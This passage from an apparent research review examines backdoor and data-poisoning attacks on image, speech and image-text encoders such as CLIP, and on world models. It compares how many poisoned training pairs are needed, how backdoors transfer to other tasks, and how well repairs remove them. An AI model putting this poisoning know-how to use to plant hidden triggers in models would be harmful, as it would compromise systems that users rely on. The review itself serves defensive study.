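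In Riaño and colleagues' arm task, the robot returned to its original goal as soon as the trigger disappeared. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained world models to favour an action chosen by the attacker both while the trigger is visible and in the steps after it disappears. The trigger is a magenta sphere in the simulated scene, visible to the robot's camera for a limited time. They tested the attack on three systems and report that the tampered ones kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance. In the attack's best result, the average squared difference between the robot's action and the attacker's was 0.026.

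Huang, Liang and colleagues provide weaker evidence of transfer than the DreamerV3 experiment does, because they assume that the attacker has the exact controller the victim will use and that the victim doesn't retrain it. Their experiments show that a brief trigger can have a lasting effect, but not that the effect would survive in a controller someone else had trained.

An encoder could in principle also carry a backdoor that reveals private data or adds a bias against a group of people. None of the encoder attacks described so far does either, but no search targeted such attacks specifically.

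### Tasks other than classification

Studies of poisoned image encoders almost always test classification. Chen, Gui and colleagues say they follow earlier work in using it "for clarity". The main exception is in speech, where Yun and colleagues tested transcription, translation and several other tasks on the same encoders.

Among image tasks, the evidence is clearest for object detection. BadEncoder almost never transferred from a SimCLR encoder to a detector, while an attack designed for detection sometimes transferred. Captioning, question answering and finding a button on a screen have also been tested, but only inside vision-language models.

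Segmentation labels every pixel of an image, and depth estimation predicts how far away each pixel's content is. Both need separate information about each part of the image, so a backdoor that changes only the vector for the whole image may have little effect on them. Object detection has the same need, which seems to be why BadEncoder failed there. An attacker might also want a segmentation model built on an encoder to miss one object while labeling everything around it correctly, which requires more control than changing a single label for the whole image.

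Abbasi and colleagues describe backdoors in detection, segmentation and video models. They warn that defences for whole-image classification do not automatically work for detectors or segmentation models, and they list the lack of shared benchmarks across tasks as a gap. However, a backdoor planted during the training of a segmentation model does not show that a backdoor in a self-supervised encoder would transfer to segmentation. No dedicated search covered encoder backdoors in segmentation, depth estimation, image retrieval or video, so it is uncertain whether anyone has tested them.

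### The number or the share of poisoned images

Most poisoning experiments pre-train encoders on far less data than is used for deployed encoders. The last column compares each pre-training set with the 400 million image-caption pairs used to train the original CLIP.

| Experiment | Pre-training examples | Poisoned examples | CLIP's training set is larger by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy alignment, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 2,500 | 8,000 |
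| Noisy alignment, ImageNet-100 | 130,000 | 650 | 3,000 |
| Saha and colleagues, full ImageNet | 1.3 million | 1,300 | 300 |
| Carlini and Terzis, backdoor | 3 million | 300 | 130 |
| Carlini and Terzis, one chosen image, no trigger | 15 million | 15 | 27 |

The experiments have been small partly because training takes a lot of compute. Carlini and Terzis used about 10,000 GPU hours to train 32 models at each of three poisoning rates, with only three million pairs.

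The implications of these experiments for a deployed encoder depend on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the data. Suppose that 300 poisoned pairs among three million are enough. For CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs, the attacker would still need only 300 if the number matters, but 40,000 if the share does. Souly and colleagues found that, for language models, the number needed stayed nearly constant as the training set grew.

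Researchers can test whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or on their share of the dataset by keeping one fixed while the dataset grows. Bansal and colleagues kept the number at 1,500 and trained CLIP models on 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million pairs. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time in every case, although the poisoned share fell to a sixth of its initial value. This agrees with Carlini and Terzis's results for 300 poisoned pairs, but it is a weak test because 1,500 was far more than necessary, and a moderate weakening of the backdoor would not have shown up in a success rate so close to 100%.

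*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons CLIP through the text in its training pairs, kept the share of poisoned pairs fixed as the dataset grew. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned pairs and then levelled off, on both Conceptual Captions and the larger YFCC collection. This suggests that success does not depend on the share alone. Carlini and Terzis's attack on a single chosen image also needed few poisoned pairs in a larger dataset, succeeding 20% of the time with 15 among 15 million.

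For planting a backdoor in CLIP, the number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, at least in datasets of up to several million pairs. But Carlini and Terzis found that 75 poisoned pairs were less effective in larger datasets, which suggests that the share still matters when the number is close to the minimum needed.

The share of training pairs that are poisoned may also affect how easily a user can remove the backdoor. Bansal and colleagues trained three models on the same number of poisoned pairs but different amounts of data, then repaired them with CleanCLIP. After the repair, the attack still succeeded 24.7% of the time in the model trained on 500,000 pairs, 10.9% with 1.5 million and 7.7% with 3 million. The share may not be the only cause, because the models trained on more data had also seen more clean examples, and a stronger repair setting lowered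 the 24.7% to 14%.

There is much less evidence for encoders trained on images alone. The noisy alignment attack succeeded more than half the time when 0.2% of ImageNet-100 was poisoned, but the experiment changed both the number of poisoned images and their share of the dataset, so it doesn't show which one matters. Saha and colleagues' weaker result on full ImageNet suggests that the share matters, but full ImageNet also has more similar classes, which could explain the difference.

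Published poisoning rates also need checking. Chen, Gui and colleagues give a rate of 0.5% for CIFAR-10, but the 2,500 poisoned images they report are 5% of the 50,000 training images. In their CLIP test, they describe 250 of 50,000 pairs as 0.05%, when it is 0.5%. The counts are plausible in both cases, so anyone comparing the stated rates would underestimate the amount of poisoned data by a factor of ten.

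Souly and colleagues varied model size and the amount of data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. None of the image-only experiments described so far used this design. For image-text models, the tests with a fixed number of poisoned pairs used at most three million training pairs. Bansal and colleagues backdoored a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs, but only by fine-tuning it afterwards.

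### The same attack on language and other data

A matched comparison would require planting the same kind of backdoor in a language encoder and a non-language encoder, adapting both in the same way and counting successful attacks by the same rule. Among the studies described so far, only the one that introduced NeuBA comes close, and its image networks were apparently trained with labels rather than self-supervision.

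Yun and colleagues adapted an attack from language models to speech, and Jin and colleagues adapted another, FAB, to images. FAB is meant to stay hidden until the user fine-tunes the model. In a CLIP encoder adapted to aerial photographs, however, the backdoor was already visible before fine-tuning, after which its success rate fell by 97.9 points. FAB worked much better in a ResNet-50 on the tumour task, with a flip rate of 58%. Neither study repeated its attack on a language model, so a weak result could be due to the kind of data, the network or how the researchers adapted the attack.

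CLIP would suit a closer comparison between text and images, because its text and image encoders learn from the same pairs. Carlini and Terzis say they also successfully attacked the text encoder, but they focus on images and give no matching figures for text. The research for this report did not include a dedicated search for matched comparisons across data types, so some may exist.
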